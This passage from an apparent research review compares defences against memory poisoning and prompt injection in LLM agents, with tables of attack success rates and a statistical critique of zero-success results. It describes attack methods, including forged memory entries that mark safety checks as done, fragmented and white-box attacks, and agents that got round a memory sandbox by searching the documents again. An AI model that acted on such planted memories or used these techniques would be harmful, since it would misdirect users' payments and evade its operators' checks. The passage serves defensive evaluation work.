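The mix of attacks can also change which defence ranks first. Louck's study of wording used blatant attacks, disguised attacks, and white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows TMA-NM's design and puts forged confirmations in the text.

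| ASR | Blatant | Disguised | White-box | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-judge detector | 6.5% | 12.2% | 12.9% | 10.6% |
| Lineage | 24.4% | 9.3% | 0% | 11.2% |

The overall scores are nearly equal, although the defences fail on different attacks. In a test with only blatant and white-box attempts, the detector would score better than lineage if more than about 42% of the attempts were blatant, and worse if fewer were.

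A larger benchmark, *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), shows similar reversals. It is separate from the attack of the same name by Wang and colleagues, and contains 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty for a defender. At level 1, a single record is harmful on its face, such as a false web address for a company service. Level 2 splits the harmful content across several records that each look innocent. A level 3 record has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as a month-end report.

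Gao and colleagues tested ten models and three types of memory, with five runs per case. They measured the behavioural corruption rate, the share of poisoned runs whose final response matches the attacker's target. They chose this name over ASR to make clear that writing or retrieving the malicious content doesn't count as a successful attack on its own.

| Corruption rate | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Overall |
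|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 62.55% |
| Memory sanitisation | 8.36% | 29.80% | 36.99% | 27.27% |
| Novelty filter | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% | 43.39% |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 20.09% |
| LLM judge at writing | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 17.84% |
| Combined defence | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 10.7% |

Memory sanitisation, a defence proposed by Sunil and colleagues, works better than the novelty filter at levels 1 and 3 but worse at level 2. This is probably because a level 2 attack needs all its fragments, so the novelty filter can break it by removing just one. The filter has no such advantage when one record carries the whole attack, and it barely helps at level 1.

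The overall scores imply that about 29% of the cases are at level 1, 21% at level 2 and half at level 3. With this mix, sanitisation performs clearly better overall than the novelty filter. The novelty filter would do better only if level 2 made up more than about 70% of the cases.

The consistency check and the LLM judge are much closer overall. The judge does better because it stops more of the level 3 cases, which make up half the test. If there were about a fifth more level 1 cases than level 3 cases, the consistency check would do better. Neither mix is obviously wrong, since nobody knows how often real attackers would use attacks of each level.

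Gao and colleagues also traced where attacks failed under defences that check entries before storage. At level 1, these defences kept the attack out of memory in 40.19% of cases. At level 2, attacks failed most often at retrieval. In 38.59% of cases, the fragments entered memory but the search didn't return them all. When it did, they corrupted the response 83.6% of the time. A system that retrieves more memories per request would therefore probably have a higher level 2 attack success rate with the same defence.

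### Signatures and random sampling

Changing the size of the memory can also change a defence's score a lot. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) combined signatures with random sampling to protect a fictional company's assistant. The attacker plants a false company policy, and an attempt succeeds if the assistant repeats it. Across 15 scenarios, attacks using unsigned entries succeeded 93–100% of the time without a defence and never with signatures. When the attacker was an ordinary user whose entries received valid signatures, signatures alone gave no protection. Both results agree with Ouyang and Hou's scripted matrix.

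Sampling is meant to deal with these signed entries. The system retrieves m candidate memories, draws five at random and generates an answer. It repeats this five times, and a second model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither. The system then returns an answer with the commonest label. With 20 candidates, one of them malicious, each draw has a 5 ÷ 20 = 25% chance of including the malicious entry. Even if that entry always corrupts the answer, the attacker needs at least three of the five draws:

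10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 0.104

Attack success should therefore be at most 10.4%, provided the labels are right. Sharma tested the bound with 450 runs per setting.

| Candidates | Malicious entries | Calculated bound | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 11 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 13 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

Attack success against the same defence with the same single poisoned entry is 8.0% or 37.8%, depending on how many legitimate memories are in the store. The defence is almost useless against three poisoned entries in the small store, and attack success was 96.2% when those entries were paraphrases of each other. In a separate test, the attacker used ordinary conversation to make the agent write the false policy itself. Sampling reduced attack success from 65.3% to 5.3% over 150 runs in the larger store.

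Sharma also presents an impossibility theorem for filters that decide only from the text of the entry and the query. According to the theorem, an attacker with unlimited attempts can find an entry that passes any fixed filter of this kind and still makes the agent repeat a false claim. The proof assumes that fluent text exists close to any query in the embedding space. It also needs to require that the filter accept ordinary entries, a condition Sharma leaves out, because a filter that rejects every entry would be perfectly safe. With that condition added, the argument is plausible and resembles Louck's T1.

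The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often a filter will fail. Content checks more than halved the corruption rate in several of Gao and colleagues' tests, which is useful even without a guarantee. The theorem also doesn't apply to Sharma's own sampling method, which chooses entries at random without reading them.

### Defences that never see the attack

Where a defence is placed can matter as much as what it looks for. Leong tested six defences on nine open-weight models, running each combination 40 times. The malicious instruction arrived in a document that the agent retrieved, and all nine models saved it to memory.

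| Where the defence acts | Defence | ASR, all nine models | ASR, seven models with reproducible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | None | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| User's message | Relevance filter or injection classifier | 88.9% | 100% |
| Retrieved documents | Small classifier or small LLM judge | 88.9% | 100% |
| System prompt | Four extra security rules | 77.8% | 100% |
| Agent's tools | Memory Sandbox | 11.1% | 0% |

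The two filters on the user's message failed because the attack never passed through them. The two retrieval filters examined the malicious document but classified it as harmless every time. One was trained on only 60 examples, and the other was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Three frontier models classified the same document as malicious. In Gao and colleagues' benchmark, an LLM judge reduced corruption from 62.55% to 17.84%. The poor result in Leong's comparison is therefore better evidence about those two detectors than about content filtering in general.

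The percentages for all nine models are less precise than they look. Nearly every model failed in either all 40 runs or none, so 77.8% means seven of the nine models failed and 11.1% means one did. The model that failed under Memory Sandbox had refused to send the email when there was no defence. Without its recall tool, it searched the document collection again, found the original instruction and followed it.

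Leong couldn't reproduce this after restarting the system, but three other models on Amazon Bedrock got round the sandbox in the same way, in 39, 22 and 13 of 40 runs. The collection contained only three documents, and almost every search returned all of them, so the original might be harder to find in a larger collection. Even so, removing recall clearly protects an agent only if the agent cannot reach the malicious source by another route.

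Leong credits a defence with an effect only if the undefended agent fails again in a fresh environment and the defended and undefended runs look the same until the defence starts to act. Leong did not credit the defence for one apparent drop from 100% to 0%, because the runs had diverged before the defence did anything.

Software errors can be equally misleading. An earlier version of Leong's test had a bug that discarded the attacker's instruction when the agent saved it. GPT-5.1 sent the email the attacker asked for in none of 10 runs with the bug and in all 10 without it. Any defence tested on that model with the bug would have appeared to stop every attack.

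### A-MemGuard at 3.8% and at 100%

Papers disagree most about consensus defences. Sharma built a version of A-MemGuard for comparison and measured an ASR of 3.8% over 450 runs, lower than the 8.0% for Sharma's own defence. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) found that another version of A-MemGuard stopped no attacks in one of their three domains.

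The FARMA attack forges the agent's records of its own reasoning. The attacker plants three entries that record a safety check as already done, then adds more that cite the earlier ones as precedent. An attempt succeeds if the agent performs the check when its memory is clean and skips it when its memory is poisoned. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini.

| ASR | No defence | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
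|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Question answering | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Online shopping | 48% | 38% | 0% |

SENTINEL, Karamchandani and colleagues' own defence, looks for signs of forgery in an entry's wording and structure. Their version of A-MemGuard compares entries with the rest of the memory and removes the outliers. The FARMA attack writes so many consistent forged entries that they become the majority. A more expensive version of A-MemGuard, which uses a language model as judge, also scored 100% on health records.

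The attacks differ in that Sharma's attacker planted only one entry, but the two versions of the defence differ even more. Sharma's version generates one answer with the retrieved memories and one without, and keeps the second if they disagree. Flooding the memory would not give the attacker a majority, because this version compares the memory-based answer with one from the model's own knowledge.

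This approach would also tend to discard true policies, because the model has no information about the fictional company and its own answer would conflict with them. Sharma does not report how many useful answers this version loses. Both versions also differ from the original design as Lin and colleagues describe it, in which the agent reasons separately from several related memories.

Sharma calls the results of 3.8% and 8.0% comparable because their confidence intervals overlap, but overlap doesn't show that two rates are equal. If the 450 runs were independent, a standard test would give a p-value of about 0.007, which favours A-MemGuard. The runs repeat the same 15 scenarios, so the evidence is weaker than that, but it doesn't support calling the two defences equal.

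### Authors who build their rivals' defences

Louck, Sharma, and Karamchandani and colleagues all built their own versions of the rival defences they tested. This can bias a comparison even without bad faith, because designers know which attacks their own system handles well and have less reason to spend weeks tuning a competitor's. Louck says that each baseline is the strongest faithful version of its class, but the two versions of lineage show how much versions of the same class can differ. Sharma is an exception to the usual pattern, reporting a better score for the rival.

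Testing a defence on its designers' own attack creates a similar problem. Karamchandani and colleagues compiled one of SENTINEL's lists of suspicious phrases by analysing the templates they had written for FARMA, so SENTINEL's success against those templates is unsurprising. They report that the central part of SENTINEL gave no significant protection against a paraphrased version of FARMA.

In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) independently rebuilt that central part and reproduced the original result. FARMA succeeded in all 180 undefended runs per model and in none with SENTINEL. They then reworded the forged entries.

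| Successful reworded attacks, out of 300 | No defence | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 295 | 300 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 294 | 297 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 133 | 133 |

The two papers agree about the attacks but not about false blocks. Karamchandani and colleagues found none in 326 legitimate entries, while Rahman and Kim report that SENTINEL blocked 33–50% of legitimate operations. One reason is probably that Rahman and Kim deliberately included legitimate entries whose wording resembled the forgeries. Their re-test is external, but they have an interest in the result because they are promoting a rival defence. Gao and colleagues' test of memory sanitisation is closer to neutral, although their own combined defence ranked first.

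### When the label is wrong

All the structural defences trust certain labels or records, and a better baseline cannot fix this weakness. FARMA's forged entries include claims that they came from the agent and have been verified. If whoever writes an entry also fills in its source, an origin-based defence will accept the false claim. Louck's monitor avoids this by setting the label itself, from an authenticated channel.

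A hijacked tool on the trusted list can still get past Louck's defence. Louck presents the requirement for two independent sources as a limit on the damage from one compromised channel, but the published algorithm applies it only when an untrusted memory has influenced the action. If a hijacked tool supplies the attacker's account number directly, no untrusted memory is involved, and the payment goes ahead without confirmation. Louck tested compromised sources only in cases where they confirmed a value from untrusted memory.

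FARMA might get past TMA-NM even when every label is correct. TMA-NM verifies the origin of an action's important details, such as the payee or recipient. FARMA doesn't change those details but gets the agent to skip a check. Louck didn't test this kind of attack.

Rahman and Kim's defence targets it directly. The trusted software keeps a separate log of the safety steps it has carried out, and the agent may skip a step only if that step is already in the log. They report an ASR of 0% across three models, for both the original and the reworded forgeries. The log has to be accurate, so this defence also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the agent's code. It protects only the steps that its operator chooses to log.

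## What does an attack success rate of zero show?

Rahman and Kim's execution log scored 0%, as did MemLineage, TMA-NM and SENTINEL in their designers' own tests. Taken alone, such a score shows only that none of the attacks the tester counted succeeded. There are four common explanations, and more than one can apply to the same result:

- The defence stopped attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.
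- The model ignored the attacks and would have done so without the defence.
- The tester ran too few trials to see a success.
- Nobody designed the attacks to get past this particular defence.

A scripted harness shows only whether the defence blocks an action that the script always attempts. In a live test, a real language model reads the memory and decides what to do. Such a test can show how often an attack misleads the agent, but its results vary from run to run and can change whenever the provider updates the model. Ouyang and Hou ran both kinds of test on MemLineage, and their live runs show that a zero can arise in different ways.

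### A model that ignored every attack

Ouyang and Hou repeated their scripted test of three attacks on three configurations with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex, trying each combination once. All nine attempts failed, including the three against the undefended agent, so MemLineage's attack success rate of zero in this test is no evidence that it works.

Ouyang and Hou attribute this result to their test setup. The user's request was the same neutral placeholder every time, so the planted instruction was unrelated to it, and the model didn't follow the instruction. They don't conclude that the model is safe, and an attack succeeded in another of their tests. That test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent carries out everyday tasks while its tools return text containing hidden instructions. The user asked the agent to pay a bill. GPT-5.3-Codex paid the correct account when there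 was no attack, but it paid the attacker when the test injected an instruction to transfer money. This was a single run, but it shows that the model isn't immune.

A larger test can also include some harmless attacks. In one of Sharma's experiments, the agent resisted the attack in three of 15 scenarios without any defence, so the defence could not improve the results in those three.

An agent that does nothing will score zero too, because a scoring program will normally record an empty reply as a failed attack. Louck excluded any model that returned empty replies more than 5% of the time, and replaced two models for this reason while developing the benchmark.

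### Six banking pairs under two profiles

Ouyang and Hou next paired three AgentDojo banking tasks with two attacker goals and ran the six pairs under several configurations. The first sweep used an ordinary agent and AgentDojo's standard attack text. For the second, they used a deliberately permissive profile, in which the agent treats workflow records from its tools as trusted instructions, and rewrote the injected text to look like such a record.

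| Pairs in which the attacker's goal was met | Ordinary profile | Permissive profile |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Signatures only | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| MemLineage, each of three settings | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The ordinary sweep provides almost no evidence about MemLineage. The undefended agent failed on only one pair, so at least five of the six zeros would probably have occurred without MemLineage.

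Under the permissive profile, every attack succeeds without the defence, so the model's caution can no longer explain the zeros. The logs also show that the gate blocked six calls in the six runs with the simplest setting, which just refuses a suspicious tool call. Another setting removes the untrusted text and lets the agent try again. With that setting, the gate blocked 31 calls because the agent kept returning to the same payment, so the number of blocked calls can exceed the number of attacks stopped.

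The permissive profile is therefore a good test of the gate but a poor guide to how often attacks succeed against deployed agents. It changes both how the agent treats tool results and the form of the attack, so the sweep cannot show which change raised the success rate. Ouyang and Hou present the profile as a stress test and say that many prompt-injection benchmarks assume a similarly vulnerable agent.

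One in six is hardly a better estimate of real risk. It comes from one model, six pairs and one fixed attack template, and a more skilful attacker might succeed much more often. Some deployed agents may resemble the permissive profile. For example, an operator who connects an agent to an invoicing system may want it to carry out the steps listed in the invoices. Six out of six is probably the more relevant figure for such an agent, but Ouyang and Hou do not estimate how common these agents are.

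Neither sweep tests long-term memory. Ouyang and Hou checked all 97 user tasks in AgentDojo and found none that carries memory from one session to another. The results show that the gate can stop a harmful call when it has the right labels, but not that those labels survive storage and rewriting.

### Live runs across two sessions

Ouyang and Hou's most relevant live test spans two sessions. In the first, the agent retrieves an untrusted document from a vendor and saves a summary of it. In the second, it retrieves only the summary and may then attempt a sensitive action. They tested three hosted models, which run on a provider's servers.

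| Runs in which the sensitive action went ahead | No defence | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-5.2 never attempted the action under any configuration, and Ouyang and Hou rightly don't count its zero as a success for MemLineage. The other two models acted on the attack in only a fifth to a quarter of undefended runs, so about 15 of the 20 defended runs with GPT-5.3-Codex would have ended harmlessly even without MemLineage. The evidence for the defence is about five expected attack successes that didn't occur, which chance might also explain.

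A scripted version of the same workflow shows why the tester should also record what the agent tried to do. MemLineage and a simple imitation of Memory Sandbox both scored zero. The agent tried to send an email under MemLineage and the gate stopped it, but under the imitation it never tried because it could not recall the summary.

### How high could the true rate be?

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. It treats the runs as a sample from a much larger number of similar runs that the tester could have made. The interval that most textbooks teach first is:

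p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n )

Here p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of trials. The factor 1.96 gives a 95% interval, so intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The formula fails when there are no successes, because p̂ = 0 makes the part after the ± sign zero. With zero successes in six runs, the interval would contain only 0%, which wrongly implies that six runs prove the true rate is exactly 0%.

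The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the expected variation from the possible true rate p instead of the observed one. It keeps every value of p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) ÷ n )

With no successes, p̂ is 0. Squaring both sides then gives:

p² ≤ 3.84 × p(1 − p) ÷ n

Dividing by p and rearranging gives a simple upper limit:

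p ≤ 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

For six trials, this is 3.84 ÷ 9.84 = 0.39, or 39%. The next table gives the limit for zeros of different sizes.

| Result | Where it comes from | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1 | One cell of the live matrix | 79% |
| 0 of 6 | MemLineage on the banking pairs | 39% |
| 0 of 10 | MemLineage with GPT-5.4-mini | 28% |
| 0 of 20 | MemLineage with GPT-5.3-Codex | 16% |
| 0 of 192 | TMA-NM on one type of attack | 2.0% |
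| 0 of 4,032 | TMA-NM in the study of attack wording | 0.1% |

The upper limit of 39% is not the most likely value, but six trials cannot exclude it. If the true rate were 39%, all six attacks would still fail with probability 0.61⁶, or about 5%.

The interval also doesn't show whether the defence caused the zero. The upper limit for GPT-5.2 is 28% both with MemLineage and with no defence, because the result was 0 of 10 both times. To judge the defence, we need to compare the defended and undefended runs.

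### Is the difference larger than chance?

Fisher's exact test suits comparisons of two small groups. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it starts by assuming that MemLineage makes no difference, so the five successful attacks were equally likely to fall in any of the 40 runs.

There are 658,008 ways to choose five runs out of 40. In 15,504 of them, or 2.36%, all five come from the 20 undefended runs. The opposite result, with all five among the defended runs, would be just as extreme. Adding the two probabilities gives a p-value of about 0.047.

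This p-value is just below the conventional limit of 0.05. If the undefended agent had acted on the attack four times instead of five, the p-value would have been 0.11. The Wilson intervals for the two groups, 11–47% and 0–16%, overlap slightly even though the p-value is below 0.05.

With GPT-5.4-mini, only two attacks succeeded, both in undefended runs. If MemLineage made no difference, the two successes would be equally likely to fall on any of the 190 possible pairs of runs, and in 45 of those pairs both runs are undefended. Doubling 45/190 gives a p-value of 0.47, so the result is compatible with chance. Ten runs per group were too few for a test with such a low undefended success rate, so this doesn't show that MemLineage failed with this model.

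One test can also combine the two models while keeping their runs in separate groups. The probability that all seven successes fall on the undefended side by chance is 0.0236 × 0.237 = 0.0056. Doubling it gives a combined p-value of about 0.011. This is reasonable evidence that MemLineage reduced the number of harmful actions in this workflow. But all 60 runs use the same workflow, so the test cannot show how well the result applies to other workflows.

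In both banking pairs, none of the six attacks succeeded against MemLineage, so the p-value differs only because the undefended result does. One success in six without the defence gives a p-value of 1, the weakest possible result, while six in six gives 0.002.

### Why a thousand reruns can count as one

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, so once we know the true success rate, the result of one run doesn't help us predict the next. Repeated runs of the same attack often break this assumption. If an attack fails because its wording doesn't suit the model, it will probably fail again when repeated.

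The 1,000 identical reruns of Ouyang and Hou's scripted matrix are the extreme case. The script fixes the outcome, so every run after the first was certain to repeat it and added no evidence about how often a real agent would be safe. The Wilson formula gives an upper limit of 0.4% for 0 of 1,000, but that figure is meaningless here.

Most live tests fall somewhere between identical and independent runs. The within-scenario correlation ρ measures how strongly runs of the same scenario agree. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if each scenario always gives the same result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses a standard correction, in which m is the number of runs per scenario and n the total number of runs:

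design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = n ÷ design effect

For the scripted matrix, ρ is 1, so a cell with 1,000 identical runs has a design effect of 1,000 and an effective sample size of 1.

The same correction applies to Sharma's tests, which ran 15 scenarios 30 times each and calculated confidence intervals as if there were 450 independent trials. Suppose the within-scenario correlation is 0.5:

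design effect = 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5

effective sample size = 450 ÷ 15.5 = 29

If such a test produced no successful attacks, the Wilson upper limit for 450 independent trials would be 0.8%. With an effective sample size of 29, it would be about 12%.

The value of 0.5 is an assumption, but a plausible one for an undefended agent. In Sharma's test with three resistant scenarios, the attack succeeded in 65.3% of 150 undefended runs. If it never succeeded in those three scenarios and the other 12 were equally vulnerable, the correlation would be between 0.4 and 0.5. In a set of defended runs, success rates for individual scenarios ranged from 6.7% to 56.7%. This implies a correlation of only about 0.03, so 450 runs are worth about 250 independent ones. One likely reason for the lower correlation is that Sharma's defence draws memories at random, so two runs of the same scenario can easily have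 different outcomes.

A small correlation still matters when there are many runs per scenario. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of 25 related prompts with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is less than a third of the number of prompts.

Repeated runs are still useful. A single pass through Sharma's 15 scenarios gave an attack success rate of 13.3%, or two successes. After 30 passes, the rate for the same configuration was 37.8%. The repeats gave a much better estimate of the risk in those 15 scenarios, but they don't show how well the defence would work in others.

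### Correcting the interval for a zero

Several methods for evaluating language models account for related trials, but most of them work poorly when the result is zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that allow for clusters (groups of related questions), and found that these were over three times as large as the usual ones in some cases. It also suggests reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. A report on a memory test would then state "15 scenarios, 450 runs" rather than only "n = 450".

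The software library *evalci* (2026) estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole clusters at random from the results. This works well when some attacks succeed and others fail. But if every result is zero, every draw contains only zeros, and the confidence interval has zero width.

The Wilson interval avoids that problem but assumes independent trials. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods in simulations of clustered questions, and only a Bayesian model that represents the clusters gave reliable intervals at all the sample sizes tested. Such a model starts with assumptions about how much scenarios differ and updates them with the data. When no attack succeeds, the data contain little information about those differences, so the interval depends heavily on the starting assumptions.

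A simpler alternative is to put the effective sample size into the Wilson formula. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls this kind of substitution a first-order heuristic, or rough approximation. It also needs a value for the correlation ρ, which can't be estimated when every result is zero. The undefended runs can provide a starting estimate, although Sharma's data show that the correlation can be quite different once a defence is switched on.

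Louck's zeros probably need a similar correction. Each of eight models made 24 undefended attempts at each of four attack types, and 19 of the 32 resulting success rates are exactly 67%, or 16 successes in 24. Independent attempts with a true rate of two thirds would produce exactly 16 successes only about 17% of the time. Three scenarios run eight times each would produce this pattern if the attack always succeeded in two and always failed in the third. In that case, the 192 defended attempts per attack type would contain only 24 different combinations of model and scenario, and the upper limit would be 14% instead of 2%.

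Louck tested TMA-NM on the memory product Mem0 with two attack scenarios, six models and eight repeats of each combination, for a total of 96 runs. TMA-NM blocked the attack in all of them. Louck's interval of 0–3.8% for the attack success rate treats the runs as independent, although they cover only two attacks.

These corrections matter less for TMA-NM than they would for a defence based on a language model's judgement. Once the labels are set, TMA-NM applies a fixed rule, so running the same attack again will almost certainly give the same decision. The main uncertainty is whether the labels would be correct in another system, which repeating the tests in this one cannot show.

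### Three attacks that fit the defence

An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the defence being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks exceeded 90% success against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority of the 12.

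Ouyang and Hou's main matrix uses a fixed sequence of attacks that doesn't exploit the attacker's knowledge of MemLineage. They also didn't test an attacker who sends trial requests to find the threshold. They separately examined three cases in which MemLineage's rules should fail, and the attack succeeded in all three under the permissive settings.

| Boundary case | How the untrusted label disappears | Stricter setting |
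|---|---|---|
| Missing parent | The agent saves a note, but the system doesn't record the untrusted entry behind it | Block sensitive actions that rely on memories with no recorded parent |
| Diluted influence | The untrusted parent scores below the threshold, while trusted parents score above it | Pass on the label across every recorded link with a score above zero |
| Fading influence | The scores fall over several rewritings until one is too low | Use a lower threshold for summaries of summaries |

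Each stricter setting stopped the attack it was meant for. The last two attacks work only when the lineage threshold is above 0, so they would have failed against the settings in the main matrix. The missing parent is more serious because it does not depend on the threshold. MemLineage normally treats the entries that the agent has just retrieved as parents of its next note. If the agent retrieved nothing before writing the note and the software declares no parent, the note has no link through which it could inherit an untrusted label.

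The stricter setting blocks any memory with no recorded parent from driving a sensitive action, but it doesn't recover the missing link. The block will also affect some legitimate memories.

These results also come from scripted checks with one outcome each. They show that each weakness exists and that a particular change closes it, but not how often an attacker could create the necessary conditions. Ouyang and Hou tested each stricter setting only against its matching case. An attacker who knew about the new settings might look for another gap, and Ouyang and Hou leave a larger search for such attacks to future work. Even so, three attacks chosen to fit MemLineage's design show more about where it fails than many repeats of the original matrix would.

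### A white-box label doesn't make an attack strong

Louck's study shows that knowing a defence's design, as a white-box attacker does, doesn't always make an attack more effective. The study tested blatant, disguised and white-box texts, with 1,344 runs of each style across eight models.

| | Blatant | Disguised | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR with no defence | 43.8% | 27.6% | 22.2% |
| ASR with an LLM-judge detector | 6.5% | 12.2% | 12.9% |
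| Reduction due to the detector | 85% | 56% | 42% |

Without a defence, the white-box attacks succeeded about half as often as the blatant ones. They were weaker than the blatant attacks on all eight models, but not always weaker than the disguised ones. The white-box texts include forged confirmations to satisfy TMA-NM's requirement for trusted sources. These confirmations serve no purpose against an agent without that requirement, and may make some models more suspicious.

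The last row shows a different order. The detector prevented 85% of the successes blatant attacks would otherwise have had, but only 42% of those from white-box attacks. The white-box texts were the worst at persuading the agent but the best at getting past the detector. A tester who looked only at the defended rates, 12.2% for disguised attacks and 12.9% for white-box attacks, might think the two were about equally good at evading the detector.

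Results for one model can be even more misleading. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the detector cut the success rate of blatant attacks from 68% to zero, but it cut the rate for the white-box texts, which were worded differently, only from 33% to 29%. A tester who reported only the blatant attacks could easily present the detector as a complete success, with a high undefended rate to support the claim.

With the detector, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero for all three styles. But its undefended rates were only 10%, 5% and 5%, so the detector had far fewer attacks to stop. On GPT-5-chat, the detector flagged nothing, and every success rate stayed at its undefended level. Averages over the eight models do not show these differences.

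Pulipaka and colleagues also found that a near-zero result for one model may not apply to another. They tested instructions telling an assistant to reject attempts to write to its memory, alone and combined with markers that separate trusted from untrusted text. Against a basic automated attack and an adaptive version, these defences reduced the writing of false memories to almost zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. They were unreliable for other models and under adaptive attack.

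A white-box attack on one defence is also not necessarily white-box for another. In Louck's study, the lineage defence stopped every white-box attack, but the attacker had prepared those texts for use against TMA-NM. An attacker targeting a lineage defence would try to remove or weaken the recorded link to the untrusted source, as in Ouyang and Hou's boundary cases.

TMA-NM had no successful attacks in all 4,032 runs, but those runs used forged confirmations, which cannot satisfy a rule that depends on origin. A stronger attack would disguise a value so that the study's text matching could not trace it from memory to action. Louck reports no attacks of that kind, and even a few would test TMA-NM harder than several thousand more runs with forged confirmations.

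## What does a defence cost in useful work?

TMA-NM stopped the attack in all 4,032 of those runs. A defence that refused every sensitive action would do the same, but it would make the agent useless. Tests should therefore report how much legitimate work the agent still completes alongside the attack success rate.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine defences on memories made from 3,680 web pages, about half of them malicious. Five had an attack success rate of 0%, but four of those five also refused all 1,856 legitimate actions, which made them useless. All five would look equally good in a table that showed only attack success rates.

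### What to count

Four measures cover most of the cost:

- Task utility = legitimate tasks completed correctly ÷ all legitimate tasks
- False-block rate = legitimate actions that the defence refuses ÷ all legitimate actions
- Utility under attack = the user's tasks completed correctly while an attack is present ÷ all such tasks
- Confirmation rate = legitimate actions that need the user's approval ÷ all legitimate actions

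Task utility and false blocks should be reported separately because an agent can fail a task even with no defence in place. In another test by Xu and colleagues, the undefended agent completed only one of 24 legitimate tasks. One defence blocked a single action, apparently in that task. Its false-block rate was only about 4% (1 of 24), but its utility was zero.

An agent can complete the user's task and still carry out the attack, so utility under attack is not simply the reverse of the attack success rate. In the six banking pairs where every attack succeeded against Ouyang and Hou's undefended permissive agent, the agent also completed two of the user's tasks. It answered the user's question about spending and sent money to the attacker in the same run.

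Defences also take time, although the structural ones take very little. Ouyang and Hou measured about 0.2 milliseconds for MemLineage to write an entry and 0.7 to check eight retrieved ones. These timings exclude the optional model that scores influence, which would add a model call to every write. Louck measured 1.3 microseconds for each TMA-NM decision, compared with about two seconds for a language model to judge the content.

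### Removing recall, or distrusting the whole context

Ouyang and Hou compared MemLineage with simplified versions of two coarser defences. One withholds all memories from the agent, in the manner of Memory Sandbox. The other, whole-context taint, refuses any sensitive action while anything untrusted is in the agent's context. The scripted tests included the three attacks from their main matrix and four harmless workflows:

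- The user saves a reminder to send an email, and the agent later sends it.
- The agent writes the reminder itself, based on a trusted note, and later sends the email.
- The agent answers an ordinary question from an untrusted document.
- The agent answers such a question from its own saved summary of an untrusted document.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless workflows kept | Mixed-context actions kept |
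|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures only | 1 of 3 | 4 of 4 | not reported |
| Removing recall | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | not reported |
| Whole-context taint | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 13 |
| MemLineage | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 9 of 13 |

Removing recall makes all four workflows fail because each one needs the agent to look something up. Whole-context taint does as well as MemLineage on them only because none puts untrusted text in the same context as a sensitive action.

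The 13 mixed-context cases do that. For example, the user wants to pay a bill from a trusted source while an untrusted note is also in the context. Whole-context taint has to refuse the payment. MemLineage can check each important detail of the tool call against a list of the sources that are allowed to supply it, which the paper calls parameter-level authority. If the payee and the amount come from the bill, the payment goes ahead whatever the note contains. If the note has changed the payee, MemLineage can restore the one from the bill. It refuses when the only evidence for a detail is untrusted.

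That last rule probably explains the four actions it lost. The 13 cases cover four kinds of tool (bank transfers, emails, file access and posts to other services), so the rule would account for all four losses if each kind of tool had one case with only untrusted evidence.

### The attacker isn't paid, but neither is the bill

The AgentDojo banking tasks show what happens to the user's request after MemLineage's gate blocks an attack. MemLineage can refuse the call, let the agent retry without the untrusted text, or repair the call by replacing only the attacker's values with trusted ones.

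| User's tasks completed | Ordinary profile | Permissive profile |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Refuse | 4 of 6 or 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Remove and retry | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Repair | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Ouyang and Hou report two different figures for refusal under the ordinary profile, 4 of 6 in their results and 2 of 6 in their discussion.

Under the permissive profile, refusal stopped every attack, but the agent completed no more of the user's tasks than it did with no defence. With either repair or retry, it completed four tasks, but repair took 4 refused and 4 corrected calls, while retry took 31 refusals.

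Repair had a large advantage in this test because the benchmark's own answers supplied the correct payee and amount, in place of a source such as an authenticated invoice from the bank. A real agent may have no trusted value to restore if the only copy of a bill is an email attachment. Repair's lead over retrying under the ordinary profile was also only one task.

### False blocks and missing labels

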